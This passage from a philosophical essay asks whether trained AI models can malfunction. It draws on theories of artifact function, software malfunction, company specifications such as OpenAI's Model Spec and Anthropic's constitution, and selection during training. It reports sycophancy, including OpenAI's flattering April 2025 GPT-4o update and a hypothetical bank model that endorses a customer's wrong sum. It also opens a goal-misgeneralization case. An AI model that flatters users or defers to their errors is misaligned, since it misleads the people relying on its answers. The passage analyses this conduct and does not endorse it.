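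Only paradigm cases of function must meet both conditions. An effect that meets just one is still a function, but a marginal one, much as a penguin is a bird although it doesn't fly. The table shows how the theory applies to four of Artiga's examples and to the can opener that never worked.

| Object and effect | Copied because of the effect? | Intended by someone in control? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
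| Hammer, driving nails | Yes | Yes | Paradigm function |
| Totem pole, strengthening group identity | Yes | No | Marginal function |
| Amulet, keeping off the evil eye | No | Yes | Marginal function |
| First can opener, opening cans | No | Yes | Marginal function |
| Rock, blocking the wind | No | No | No function |

So the theory gives a function to every artifact that was a problem for the copying account. Artiga also disagrees with Baker, who said that an amulet can't malfunction because nothing could do its job. Artiga thinks we can still judge the amulet by what it is supposed to do. He drops the requirement that a function have physical support, arguing that scientists who say a homeopathic remedy doesn't work are assuming that it is for curing people.

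Artiga calls these functions marginal mostly because they explain less. We can infer a lot about a thing's shape from knowing that it is an umbrella, but almost nothing from knowing that it is an amulet. This reason makes sense for amulets but is odd for prototypes. The first can opener's function explains nearly everything about its shape, because the inventor chose each part to open cans. And if it doesn't open them, that seems just as much a failure as it would be for a can opener from a shop.

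On this theory, users can also give artifacts functions, because their intentions satisfy the second condition. Scraping pans is therefore a marginal function of the cook's fork, and turning screws is a marginal function of a coin for as long as somebody means to use it that way. Artiga replies that the coin doesn't turn into a screwdriver, because its function as money is more central. But this makes the difference between proper and accidental functions one of degree. The theory implies that if the coin slips out of the screw, it has failed at one of its functions, though only a marginal one.

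The ranking doesn't settle cases where two functions each meet a different condition. Suppose a company makes a syrup to stop coughs. It doesn't stop them, but it makes people sleepy, and for thirty years customers have kept buying it because they slept well, without working out why. The company intends the syrup to stop coughs, but an effect nobody intends explains its success. The company then changes the recipe, and the new syrup stops coughs but keeps people awake. The change has fixed the syrup if the company's purpose determines its function, but has made it defective if the history of copying does.

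## Does a trained model have a specification that it can fail to meet?

A specification states what a product is supposed to do, and it is written before the product is made or separately from it. A company that makes cough syrup, for example, can write down what the syrup is for and test each batch against that. Engineers who write ordinary software usually work from a specification too. It is less clear that a trained model has one, because nobody writes the weights that determine its behavior. Some philosophers argue that even a copy of an ordinary program can't malfunction.

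### Can a copy of a program malfunction?

*On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014) distinguishes two ways an artifact can malfunction. An artifact *dysfunctions* if it does less than it should. For example, a car's starter motor with a few missing teeth usually starts the engine but sometimes fails. An artifact *misfunctions* if it can do its job but also has an unwanted, avoidable effect. For example, some Olympus film cameras took good pictures but overheated and could burn the photographer.

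The effect has to be avoidable because many good products have unwanted effects. Petrol cars pollute, but we don't call them faulty for it, because they can't burn petrol without polluting. Floridi and colleagues expect this judgment to change as clean cars become widely available at a similar cost. They also consider defining a camera's function as taking pictures *without burning anyone*, which would turn every misfunction into a dysfunction. They reject this because, as Vaesen argued about razors, the list of things to avoid would never end.

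Whether a thing dysfunctions depends on what we can reasonably expect of its type. A cheap dart gun that often misses is not dysfunctional if other guns of that type miss as often. This argument can also be applied to software.

1. A copy dysfunctions only if it is less reliable or less effective than one can justifiably expect for copies of its type.
2. All copies of a program contain the same instructions.
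3. So if the hardware is sound, no copy does worse than the others.
4. So no copy dysfunctions, and a failing that all copies share is a fault in the design.

Suppose a programmer means to write a program that multiplies two numbers but types a plus sign by mistake. Given 3 and 4, it returns 7. Floridi and colleagues say we should judge a copy of this program as an adding program, and it adds correctly. The programmer made a mistake, but the copy follows its instructions.

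Floridi and colleagues treat unwanted effects in the same way. A graphics upgrade for the online game EVE Online deleted a file that Windows uses to start up, and some players' computers would not restart (Thorsteinsson 2007, *About the boot.ini issue*). Every copy of the upgrade had this flaw, so there was no normal copy to compare the others with. Floridi and colleagues conclude that the copies didn't misfunction.

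They do allow a *type* of program to misfunction, in a loose sense. For example, a version of Microsoft Word might restart whenever someone types in English, switches to Hebrew and indents the text to the right. If a rival word processor meets the same requirements without restarting, Word misfunctions by comparison. If there were no rival, we could still compare Word with a possible program that met the requirements without restarting.

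The weakest step is judging the faulty multiplier as an adding program. Someone who buys a program for multiplying can justifiably expect it to multiply, and Baker would say that it malfunctions, as the Ford Pinto did despite being built as designed. So the dispute is partly about the word "malfunction". But Floridi and colleagues are right that we can't find a fault by comparing copies if all the copies share it. To say that the multiplier is wrong, we need to know that it was supposed to multiply, and we can't learn that from the code.

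### Control and self-containment

Wybo Houkes, who helped develop the theory of use plans, has since co-written a reply, *Can't Software Malfunction?* (De Haas and Houkes 2025). It argues that the case against malfunction rests on two assumptions. The first, *complete control*, is that an engineer fully determines a machine's behaviour through the software. The second, *self-containedness*, is that the software is a single unit that doesn't depend on anything else. If both were true, every failure on sound hardware would trace back to something the engineer wrote.

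De Haas and Houkes reject both assumptions. Software has become too complex for any technique to find every fault in it reliably, so engineers don't have complete control. Many people also help create and run it, so it isn't self-contained. They conclude that a digital product can perform badly even if the hardware is sound and nobody made a design error. *Can't software malfunction?*, de Haas's (2025) short summary of the paper, adds that there is generally no single clear answer to what failed, why it failed and who could have anticipated it.

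The point about complexity doesn't refute the argument on its own. A design error that nobody could have found is still a design error, though it may be unfair to blame the engineer for it. The point about self-containedness is stronger, and a mistake at OpenAI illustrates it. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company shortened the time that its GPT-5.2 model spent reasoning at some settings on 10 January 2026. The change also accidentally lowered the "Extended" setting, which the company restored on 4 February. For over three weeks, people who asked for longer reasoning got less of it than before, although nothing in OpenAI's explanation suggests that a chip had failed or that the model's weights were at fault. We could call the setting part of the design, but if "design" includes everything that anyone does to a running service, saying that all software faults are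 design faults tells us little.

The argument about copies still applies to trained models. A chatbot usually chooses its words partly at random, so one copy can answer the same question correctly today and incorrectly tomorrow. But copies with the same weights and settings give each answer with the same probability, so no copy is less reliable than another. If the bank's model tends to agree with customers' wrong sums, installing a fresh copy won't help. Floridi and colleagues argue that we should look for the fault in the design, but with a trained model it is harder to say what the design is.

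### A model that nobody specified

We can check each stage of an ordinary program's development against the one before. Floridi and colleagues use the example of a program that computes factorials (the factorial of 4 is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 24). Someone wants factorials, an engineer specifies a program that takes a whole number and returns its factorial, and a programmer chooses a method and writes it in a language such as C. If the program returns 10 for an input of 4, we can work backwards and find that somebody added where they should have multiplied.

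Buda, Manganini and Primiero (2025), in *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations*, argue that a learned model has no such chain. It gets its functionality during training, so its specification is the output of a process instead of the starting point. In their view, a learned model therefore lacks a functional specification of its own, and we should consider it together with the process that produced it. They divide the whole system into three parts:

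- the *training sample*, which is the data;
- the *training engine*, which is the program that fits a model to the data; and
- the *learned model*, which results from running the engine on the sample.

Engineers can specify the training engine like any other program, but the learned model is a program without a functional specification.

Buda and colleagues then sort errors into three classes. *Errors of design* are inconsistent or incomplete choices in the sample or the engine. For example, one common penalty takes the logarithm of a probability, so the model's output must always be between 0 and 1. If an engineer pairs it with an output layer that can produce any positive number, the penalty may be undefined. An engineer might also forget to set how many examples the engine processes at a time. The data in the sample can also contradict themselves or leave things out.

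*Errors of prediction* are mismatches between the model's output and the truth. Buda and colleagues consider them inevitable. Their stronger reason is that data contain noise. They write Y = F(X) + ε, where X is the input, Y is the true answer, F is the pattern connecting them and ε is the effect of everything unmeasured. Training finds only an approximation of F, and even F would differ from the true answer by ε. They also cite a theorem that all classification methods do equally well when averaged over every possible dataset, but this is weak support, since nobody needs a model that works on every possible dataset.

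*Errors of justification* are right answers for the wrong reasons. In one experiment, a classifier learned to distinguish wolves from dogs, but most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow, so it learned to look at the background. It would label a wolf in snow correctly, but it might also label a husky in snow as a wolf.

All three kinds of error could affect the bank's model. The lab says it aims for accuracy, but its ratings favour agreeable answers, which looks like an inconsistency in the sample. Telling the customer that she will have 1,110 euros is an error of prediction, and it can't be attributed to noise, because compound interest has no noise term ε. If she had typed the correct figure, 1,102.50 euros, and the model had agreed only because she said it, that would have been an error of justification.

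### The man with feminine features

Buda and colleagues argue that functional correctness and correct output do not always coincide. Their example is a face-recognition system that classifies people as male or female by their gender traits. If it labels a man with feminine features as female, it has done what it was meant to do, because it classified him by his features, but the label is wrong. If it labels him male, the label is right, but the training data hardly justify it, because such features go with the label "female" there.

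They also point out that several models can do equally well on a test and still disagree about particular cases. One model might label this man male while another labels him female. If both were trained on the same data and score equally well, neither the data nor the score determines which is defective. Somebody has to say whether the system is supposed to classify faces by their features or to label each person correctly.

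This is a strong argument that training data can't replace a specification, but it doesn't show that a learned model can't have one. The example starts from an *intended* function, classifying faces by gender traits, which Buda and colleagues call the system's functional specification. A prediction error likewise requires a true label, and someone has to decide what counts as true. In the formula, someone has to choose F. If F is the correct balance of an account, 1,110 is an error, but it could be a good prediction if F is what people tend to type next in conversations like this one.

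"Specification" seems to have two meanings. It can mean a stage in writing a program, from which a programmer works out the code. Nobody works out a model's weights this way, so Buda and colleagues are right that a learned model lacks a specification in this sense. The word can also mean a statement of what a product should do, regardless of how it comes to do it. A brewer can specify a beer without specifying what each yeast cell does. A model could have a specification in this second sense if somebody has stated what it should do. The specification can't be whatever training produces, because then the model could never fail to meet it.

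### Are language models for telling the truth?

Perhaps we don't need a written specification, because it is obvious what the designers wanted. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* defends a view of this kind while addressing a different question, whether a language model's sentences mean anything. Some critics say these sentences are only patterns that people read meaning into. The philosopher Steffen Koch replied that a name in a model's output refers to a person because training connects the model to people who used the name.

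The paper rejects Koch's explanation because training uses people's posts only as data about sequences of words, as someone might count the occurrences of "and" in philosophy books without caring what the books mean. It bases its own explanation on what designers make an artifact to do. A thermostat that displays "The temperature is 70.3 F" states a truth, although it has no intentions, because people designed it to state the temperature. Similarly, designers made language models to produce true sentences relevant to people's queries, so that is their proper function. If an exact duplicate of a model came together by accident, it would produce the same words, but they would not be true or false.

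The paper borrows the term "proper function" from Millikan but bases the function on the designers' intentions. In her terms it would presumably be a derived function, like that of the first can opener. The designers can't explain how the weights produce an answer, but this doesn't matter, because an inventor can also build a can opener without knowing much about metals. If the paper is right, the bank's model failed to perform its function, because its reply was relevant but false.

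Giving true and relevant answers seems the right function when a bank's customer asks for a calculation, but it is too simple for the other things people do with language models. A false sentence in a ghost story isn't a failure, and most developers don't want a model to give a true and relevant answer to someone who asks how to make a bomb. We therefore need a fuller account of what the designers intend, and some of them have published one.

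### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which introduced the current version of the company's Model Spec on 29 October 2026, describes the document as a "public description of how we want our models to behave". OpenAI organized this version around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a model should serve what people intend, limit harm, be honest and open, help people decide for themselves, and take care over its work and the people it affects. OpenAI also adjusted some default behaviours and dropped much of its detailed guidance on style. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judges the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice.

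OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the core of the Model Spec as a "chain of command", which ranks instructions by who gave them. A few hard rules come first, such as refusing to help make a bomb, and neither the businesses that build on a model nor its users can override them. Most of the other rules are defaults. Users can override the default of truthfulness, but only by asking explicitly, for example by requesting a ghost story. This is a more plausible account of the designers' purpose than "true, relevant sentences".

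The Spec can also determine the right response when truth doesn't help decide it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a test in which a developer tells the model to reply with a single haiku, whatever happens, and a user asks for three to choose from. The right response is one haiku because the developer's instruction outranks the user's. A model that wrote three would fail by OpenAI's standard, even though a single haiku may disappoint the user.

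It is less clear whether the Spec is a specification in the engineer's sense. OpenAI calls it partly a description of its models and partly a target, usually set zero to three months ahead of the present. OpenAI expects its models to fall short of the Spec in at least a few areas, whereas a ladder factory expects every ladder it ships to meet its specification.

OpenAI calls it "a serious bug" if training accidentally teaches a model to behave in a way that conflicts with the Spec. It lists other reasons for a mismatch without calling them bugs: training may not have caught up with a new version of the Spec, and it can't cover every situation. A model may also have produced the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently elsewhere. Buda and colleagues would call this an error of justification.

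OpenAI fixes a serious bug by changing either the model's behaviour or the Spec. The Spec can still set a standard at any given time, provided that OpenAI doesn't simply rewrite it to match whatever its models do. Engineers also revise specifications when they learn that a requirement was a mistake, and their software still has requirements to meet. But if OpenAI always changed the Spec to fit the behaviour, its models couldn't fail to meet it.

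Guo and Wolfe measured how far OpenAI's models fall short, using 596 short conversations that each tested one of 225 points in the Spec. GPT-5 Thinking graded each response from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o, an older model, complied 72 per cent of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89 per cent, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 per cent. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because the conversations aren't weighted by importance or by how often such cases come up.

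The figures show that a model can fail to meet the Spec and that people can check whether it does. But they don't show that 28 per cent of GPT-4o's responses were defective, because OpenAI had changed the Spec since it trained the older models, and GPT-4o may have lost points for breaking rules that didn't exist when it was trained. A kettle made in 1990 does not become defective when somebody publishes a stricter standard in 2026, though we may have good reason to replace it.

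### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic calls its document for the Claude models a constitution. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026) reports that the company published the first version in May 2023 and replaced it in January 2026. The new version includes some firm prohibitions, such as a ban on helping to make biological weapons, but mostly explains principles. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude’s ‘Constitution’ in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns*, Anthropic thinks it has to explain to its models why it wants certain behaviour, "rather than merely specify what we want them to do".

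Anthropic sees its constitution as more than a specification. The document is meant to describe a certain kind of entity, which Anthropic then trains Claude to become. This is closer to Korsgaard's account of a house than to a list of requirements, because a model would fall short by being a poor example of its kind. Such failures are also harder to identify, since two people can easily agree on whether a response contains one haiku but may disagree about whether it shows good judgment.

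Anthropic writes in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) that the document is for its mainline, general-access models, and that some of its specialized models don't fully fit it. A specialized model isn't defective just because it departs from a document written for other models.

When mainline models fell short of the first constitution, Anthropic put some of the blame on the document. SiliconANGLE reports that one of the main reasons for replacing the old guidelines was that Claude had struggled to apply them to new situations. Blaming the document seems reasonable if the guidelines were a means of getting good behaviour. But it implies that Anthropic was judging both the model and the document by a further aim, which the document only partly expressed.

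### Which came first, the document or the behaviour?

If a company writes down what its model already does, the result is a description that the model trivially meets. OpenAI's first Model Spec, from 2024, was partly like this. *Introducing the Model Spec* explained that the document brought together documentation already in use at OpenAI, along with the company's experience and research. Interconnects' *OpenAI’s Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions* found it funny that the document appeared only after ChatGPT's problems had become familiar. It also welcomed the document, because people could now tell which of ChatGPT's odd habits OpenAI intended and which were side effects.

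Since then, the Spec and the models have influenced each other. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains that the second version drew on feedback and lessons from real use. The Spec once advised models to show their work before answering hard calculations. Newer models learned to do this in training without the advice, and in August 2026 OpenAI removed guidance written for models that didn't reason before answering. But OpenAI also trains models to follow the Spec and tests them against it, so for those models at least part of the document came before the behaviour.

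Anthropic's constitution has a more direct effect on training. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that the company uses it to produce artificial training data and to rank a model's responses. The document therefore helps explain why a model trained this way behaves as it does. That partly answers Eaton's complaint about magic, since we can trace a route from the maker's purpose to the weights. But the route goes through a training score, which may reward something other than what the maker intended.

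### The flattering update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the model flattered them and praised bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. The company's Model Spec already included an instruction to avoid sycophancy, which means flattering people or agreeing with them just to please them.

In an account published that May, OpenAI traced the problem to several changes in training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the company believed that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update had done well in OpenAI's usual tests, and the small group of users who tried it first seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly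 off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

The reward signal had diverged from the stated aim, and OpenAI chose the stated aim. It could have kept the update and changed the Spec to allow more flattery, but it restored the earlier version of the model. In its explanation, OpenAI treated users' ratings as an imperfect measure of what it wanted. That explanation is better evidence that the Spec set the standard than the withdrawal alone, since a company may withdraw an unpopular product that works exactly as intended.

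In Floridi and colleagues' terms, the updated model misfunctioned if it still answered questions well but added flattery, and dysfunctioned if the flattery replaced honest answers. It probably did both in different conversations. Another case that year looks more like a misfunction. OpenAI's June 2025 release notes describe an update meant to improve the length of the o4-mini model's responses. The company withdrew the update within a week because monitoring tools had detected more content that needed flagging.

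### What the makers' standard implies for the bank's model

If the lab in the bank example meant what it published about accuracy, the ratings were a poor means to the accurate and pleasant assistant it wanted. The high scores don't show that the lab or the raters wanted the model to agree with wrong sums, since each rater only chose the better of two answers. By the makers' standard, then, a model is defective if it endorses the customer's figure of 1,110 euros because she suggested it. Floridi and colleagues would say the defect is in the design and not in the bank's copy, but the bank has a faulty product either way.

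The verdict is less certain if the lab wasn't sincere. Suppose its managers knew the ratings favoured flattery and kept using them because flattering models sell. An intentionalist who looks only at what the makers really wanted may have to say the model works as intended. The ICE theory gives more weight to what designers tell users, which would make it easier to hold the lab to its published statement.

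One wrong answer also doesn't prove the model is defective. The lab said its model should be accurate, not that it would never make a mistake, and Floridi and colleagues point out that a sound anti-aircraft missile sometimes misses. The bank could learn more by asking the model many times what 1,000 euros will grow to, sometimes adding that the answer is surely 1,110. If the model usually gives 1,102.50 when asked only the question but usually agrees when 1,110 is suggested, then it can do the sum but defers to the customer. That would be a defect by the lab's published aim, and the bank should expect to find it in every copy of the model.

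## Does training give a model functions that its makers did not choose?

The lab's published aim gives the bank a standard for its model, but the model's weights were changed by ratings that favoured agreeable answers, not by that aim. On a selected-effect theory, forks got their function from a history of copying, whatever any one maker intended. If training shapes a model in a similar way, the function of the bank's model might be to agree with people, even though nobody at the lab chose that.

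But unlike forks, weights don't have ancestors in any obvious sense, because training adjusts the same weights in place. So the argument needs a version of the theory that allows a thing to acquire a function within its own lifetime.

### Functions that come from learning

Some nerve cells in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, outlast others because of their size, shape or connections. Garson thinks this is enough to give them new functions, even though nerve cells don't have offspring. In another of Garson's examples, an infant learns that a piercing cry brings her father more reliably than a softer one. She starts using the piercing cry more, and bringing her father becomes its function, though she never planned it.

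*A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (Garson 2016) defines a trait's function as an activity that contributed to its bearer's differential reproduction or differential retention within a population. Differential retention means that some things last longer than others because of what they do. Garson argues that the older theory was attractive because it explained both why a trait exists and how it can malfunction. A history of retention explains both equally well, so requiring reproduction looks arbitrary.

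Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory has weaker requirements about populations. Shea calls an outcome a *task function* of a system if the system produces it robustly and the outcome is either stabilized or intentionally designed. "Robustly" means in response to a range of inputs and under a range of conditions. An outcome is stabilized if producing it in the past helped cause the system, or others in its lineage, to produce it again. This can happen through natural selection, learning or, in an organism, survival. All three stabilize a mountain chickadee's retrieval of the food it has hidden, but learning alone would be enough.

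Since design and stabilization are alternative sources of function in Shea's theory, a trained model can have some functions that its makers intended and others that they didn't. The theory doesn't determine which of these functions we should use to judge whether the model is defective.

### Does gradient descent select anything?

Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts a network's weights in small steps to lower a penalty called the loss. A model small enough to train by hand makes it easier to judge how far this resembles selection.

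Suppose a model watches a conveyor belt and should give a score of 1 when a tomato goes past. It has two inputs, x1 for round shape and x2 for red colour, and its score is s = w1x1 + w2x2. Every tomato in the training pictures is round and red, which the camera software records as x1 = 1 and x2 = 2. Both weights start at zero. The loss is (s − 1)², so its slope is 2(s − 1) for the shape weight and 4(s − 1) for the colour weight. At each step, the program subtracts 0.05 times each weight's slope from that weight.

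| Step | w1 (shape) | w2 (colour) | Score | Remaining error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.175 | 0.35 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| End | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |

The colour weight grows twice as fast because its input is twice as large. At the end, colour supplies 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 of the score and shape supplies 0.2.

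The case against calling this selection is that there is only one model, with no rivals, and the program discarded nothing. Garson's theory requires a population because, without that requirement, rocks would have functions under the theory. On a beach, soft rocks wear away sooner than hard ones, so hard rocks are retained because of their hardness. But nobody thinks that a rock's hardness has the function of resisting erosion, or that a rock has malfunctioned when it crumbles.

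Garson first replied that the rocks aren't a population, because how fast one erodes doesn't affect the others. Critics then described rocks that grind against each other as they roll down a mountain. So in 2024 Garson added that the members of a population must affect each other's prospects *by using common resources*. For example, an animal that drinks from a small pool leaves less water for the others. The rolling rocks damage each other, but they don't use common resources.

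One could look for such a population inside the model. In the tomato example, the two weights do affect each other. Each grows only while there is error left to remove. The error is a little like the water in the pool, since whatever the colour weight removes is no longer there for the shape weight. Without the colour input, the shape weight would have grown to 1 instead of stopping at 0.2.

The comparison is strained, however, because a weight doesn't need an error signal to persist. A weight of 0.2 stays at 0.2 once training stops changing it. The comparison works better when developers use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. A weight then keeps its size only if the loss keeps counteracting the shrinkage, so weights that don't help reduce the loss fade toward zero.

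Training with rewards is closer to Garson's examples. A language model's probabilities for all possible answers to a question add up to 1, so making one answer more likely makes others less likely. If a model produces several answers and training raises the probability of those that score well, the answers compete for a limited total probability, much as the infant's cries compete for use.

Gradient descent also differs from selection in its timing. At the start of the tomato example, both weights are zero, so neither has done anything useful yet. The program raises the colour weight because a higher value *would* reduce the error. Rosa Cao describes a proposal that a trait's function is what it is under selection pressure to do, and the example fits that proposal better than it fits theories that base functions on past success. But developers usually freeze the weights before customers use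 the model, and it is hard to see what pressure a frozen model is under.

From the second step on, past contributions do matter. If somebody reset the colour weight to zero, the error would return and training would push the weight up again. The model gives high scores to tomatoes because doing so lowered the loss, which is all Shea's condition about learning requires.

Brandon Conley, one of Garson's critics, would keep the copying requirement and rely on Millikan's derived functions. A connection between nerve cells would get its function from the mechanism that prunes such connections, because that mechanism has a history of being copied. A model's weights could get a function in the same way. People have copied gradient-descent programs for decades because these programs lower whatever loss they are given, so the weights such a program produces would have the derived function of keeping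 that loss low.

Gradient descent therefore fits Garson's definition badly, at least in the simplest case, but it fits Shea's well and can borrow a function in the way Conley describes. For the question of defects, whether we call it selection matters less than whether the history of training explains the model's behavior, and it plainly does. But we learn very little about what a model is for from "keeping the loss low", and philosophers who want a more informative answer have to say what the loss made the model track.

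### What training selects in a language model

Some of the most detailed answers come from philosophers who ask whether a language model's internal states represent anything. They use teleosemantics, a family of theories on which a state represents whatever it has the function of carrying information about. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) argues for a different approach, based on people's purposes, but first explains teleosemantics with an example about frogs. If a certain brain activity helped ancestral frogs reproduce because it carried information about flies, the same activity in frogs today represents flies.

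Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) apply this to language models in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They accept that a model's immediate function is to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). But they argue that a model can have further functions that it performs by predicting tokens, as a clerk can inform a customer by typing.

Their main argument is about fine-tuning. Suppose the raters always prefer the more truthful of two answers. Some internal states help the model produce the preferred answers because they carry information about the world. Training keeps and strengthens those states for that reason, so they acquire the function of tracking the world. States can have this function even in a model that isn't very accurate, and when such a model makes things up, those states have failed to perform their function.

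Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pretraining can sometimes have the same effect. The best evidence comes from board games. Researchers trained a small network, Othello-GPT, solely to predict the next move in lists of Othello moves, and found internal states that corresponded to the positions of the pieces. When they altered those states, the network's predictions changed to match the altered board. Tracking the board makes legal moves much easier to predict, so training for prediction favoured states that tracked it.

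Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, objects that it would be odd if fine-tuning, a fairly marginal procedure, made the difference between a model whose words are about something and one whose words aren't. He points out that pretraining is what makes these models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and having a function are separate matters, since many simple organisms have states with functions and a very impressive system might have none.

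That reply is convincing, since a small change in what training rewards can change what counts as success. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) makes the same distinction. A model that has only been through pretraining has the function of predicting the most likely next token, because only the frequencies of words affected its weights. If raters then reject answers for being nonsensical or false, sense and truth become part of the explanation of what the model does. *Are language models rational?* (2024) goes further and argues that fine-tuning for truthfulness can turn a model's internal states into beliefs.

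*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) takes the opposite view, that models learn only to predict tokens throughout training, including fine-tuning. This is a fair description of the mechanism, because every update changes only the probabilities of tokens. But it leaves out why one token counted as better than another. When a rater prefers "1,102.50" to "1,110" because she has done the calculation, her calculation is part of why the weights changed.

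### The rater in the middle

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, raises an objection that is harder to answer. It accepts teleosemantics but disputes what training selects for. It concludes that a pretrained model's internal states represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects those states towards what people *believe*, as shown in the texts they write and the ratings they give.

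A rater who wrongly believes that two years' interest at 5 per cent comes to 11 per cent will mark "1,110 euros" as the more accurate answer for a deposit of 1,000 euros, and training will make the model more likely to give that answer. Her ratings reward answers that match her beliefs, which are accurate only when those beliefs are true. The reward therefore depends directly on what she believes, and on the facts only so far as they have influenced her beliefs.

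In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2023) uses the frog to make a similar point. A frog that snaps at a pellet goes hungry regardless of what anyone thinks about pellets. A language model has no such contact with the things it describes, and Cojocariu says the model's history of selection gets its connection with the world from human raters. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) adds that people can easily distort the truths that reach a model this way.

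Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that indirect connections are normal. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think and talk about it because they learned of it from others. This example shows that information can pass through other people. However, the ICML paper denies that training selects for the facts rather than for the raters' opinions of them, and the example doesn't quite refute that.

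A better reply is that the answer depends on how the developer produced the rewards. If a program checks each sum and rewards only correct answers, the rewards don't depend on what any rater believes. There is a good case that a model trained this way has the function of adding correctly. If customers or hired raters pick the answer they like, the ICML paper's conclusion seems closer to the truth. It may even be too generous, because people sometimes prefer an answer they don't believe.

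### What accident can't supply

If history determines function, two identical models can differ in function. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine two models with exactly the same weights, one trained in the usual way and the other produced by chance. The two would behave identically, but nothing in the second model's past makes some of its answers successes and others failures, so Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that its internal states represent anything. The second model resembles Millikan's accidental double of a person, whose heart would not be for pumping blood.

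They also describe a model that has only been pretrained but, by coincidence, ends up with the same weights as a fine-tuned one. It has a history, but not one that would give it the function of answering truthfully.

This result may be acceptable for theories of representation, but it is harder to accept in an account of defects. If a bank unknowingly installed the accidental model and it told customers the wrong interest, the customers would have the same complaint as before, and no test of the model could show the bank that it had no grounds for complaint.

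A real history of selection also doesn't make everything a model can do a function, just as it doesn't make thumping a function of the heart. Elber-Dorozko points out in *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience* that people can play chess although evolution didn't adapt brains for it. Similarly, if a model can write limericks about mortgages only because training made it good at verse and at finance, writing them is a side effect, and on a selected-effect theory a bad limerick isn't a malfunction.

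### Round things, red things and flies

In the tomato example, we know the model's whole history, including the size of each training step, but it is still unclear what the model has the function of detecting.

Suppose that, once the model is trained, a green tomato comes down the belt, followed by a red pepper that isn't at all round. The tomato has x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, so it scores 0.2. The pepper has x1 = 0 and x2 = 2, so it scores 0.8. If the machine keeps anything that scores above 0.5, it throws away the tomato and keeps the pepper. Both decisions are wrong if the model is for detecting tomatoes, and both are right if it is for detecting red things. If it is for detecting *ripe* tomatoes, throwing away the green tomato was right and keeping the pepper was wrong. The training pictures are consistent with all three purposes.

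Colour supplies most of the model's score only because the camera software recorded redness as 2. If it had recorded redness as 1, both weights would have ended at 0.5, and shape and colour would have contributed equally. It would be strange to conclude that the model is mainly for detecting colour, because what it is for would then depend on an engineer's choice of units.

The starting weights matter too, because any pair of weights for which w1 + 2w2 = 1 fits every training picture perfectly. If the shape weight had started at 0.8 and the colour weight at zero, training would have ended at 0.84 and 0.08, with shape supplying 0.84 of the score and colour 0.16. That model would keep the green tomato and throw away the pepper, even though it had been trained on the same pictures and reached the same loss as the original.

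Philosophers have argued over a version of this problem for decades. Frogs snap at flies, but also at small dark pellets that experimenters move past them, so the detector in the frog's brain could be for flies, for small dark moving things or for food. Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection can't settle which. If nearly every small dark moving thing where frogs evolved was a fly, then snapping at flies and snapping at small dark moving things fed the frogs equally well. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the same difficulty for machine learning. If a horse in poor light triggers the state that dogs usually trigger, what makes that state represent dogs?

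One reply is that selection favours a property only if the property affects what gets selected. Elliott Sober's example is a child's toy in which balls fall through a series of holes, and only the smallest reach the bottom. The smallest balls all happen to be green. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them *for* being small, because their colour doesn't affect whether they pass.

This reply can't decide between shape and colour for the tomato model, because both features raised the score and so both helped to lower the loss. It would work if one of them had done nothing. The training history does rule out features that had no causal effect. If every training picture also had a blue label that the camera didn't record, the model wouldn't be for detecting blue labels.

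Selected-effect theorists also disagree about the frog. Neander says that the detector represents something small, dark and moving, because that is what it responds to. Millikan says that it represents food, because that is what the frog's digestion needed from past snaps. So a frog that swallows a pellet has made a mistake on Millikan's view, but its detector has worked correctly on Neander's. On Neander's approach, the tomato model presumably represents some mixture of roundness and redness. To apply Millikan's approach, we would have to ask who benefited from the high scores and how, which would mean looking at the people who wanted tomatoes rather than at the weights.

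### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately created the same kind of ambiguity. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points by reaching a coin. Training made the agents, programs that choose the character's moves, more likely to make moves that led to points. In every training level, the coin was at the far right. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place.

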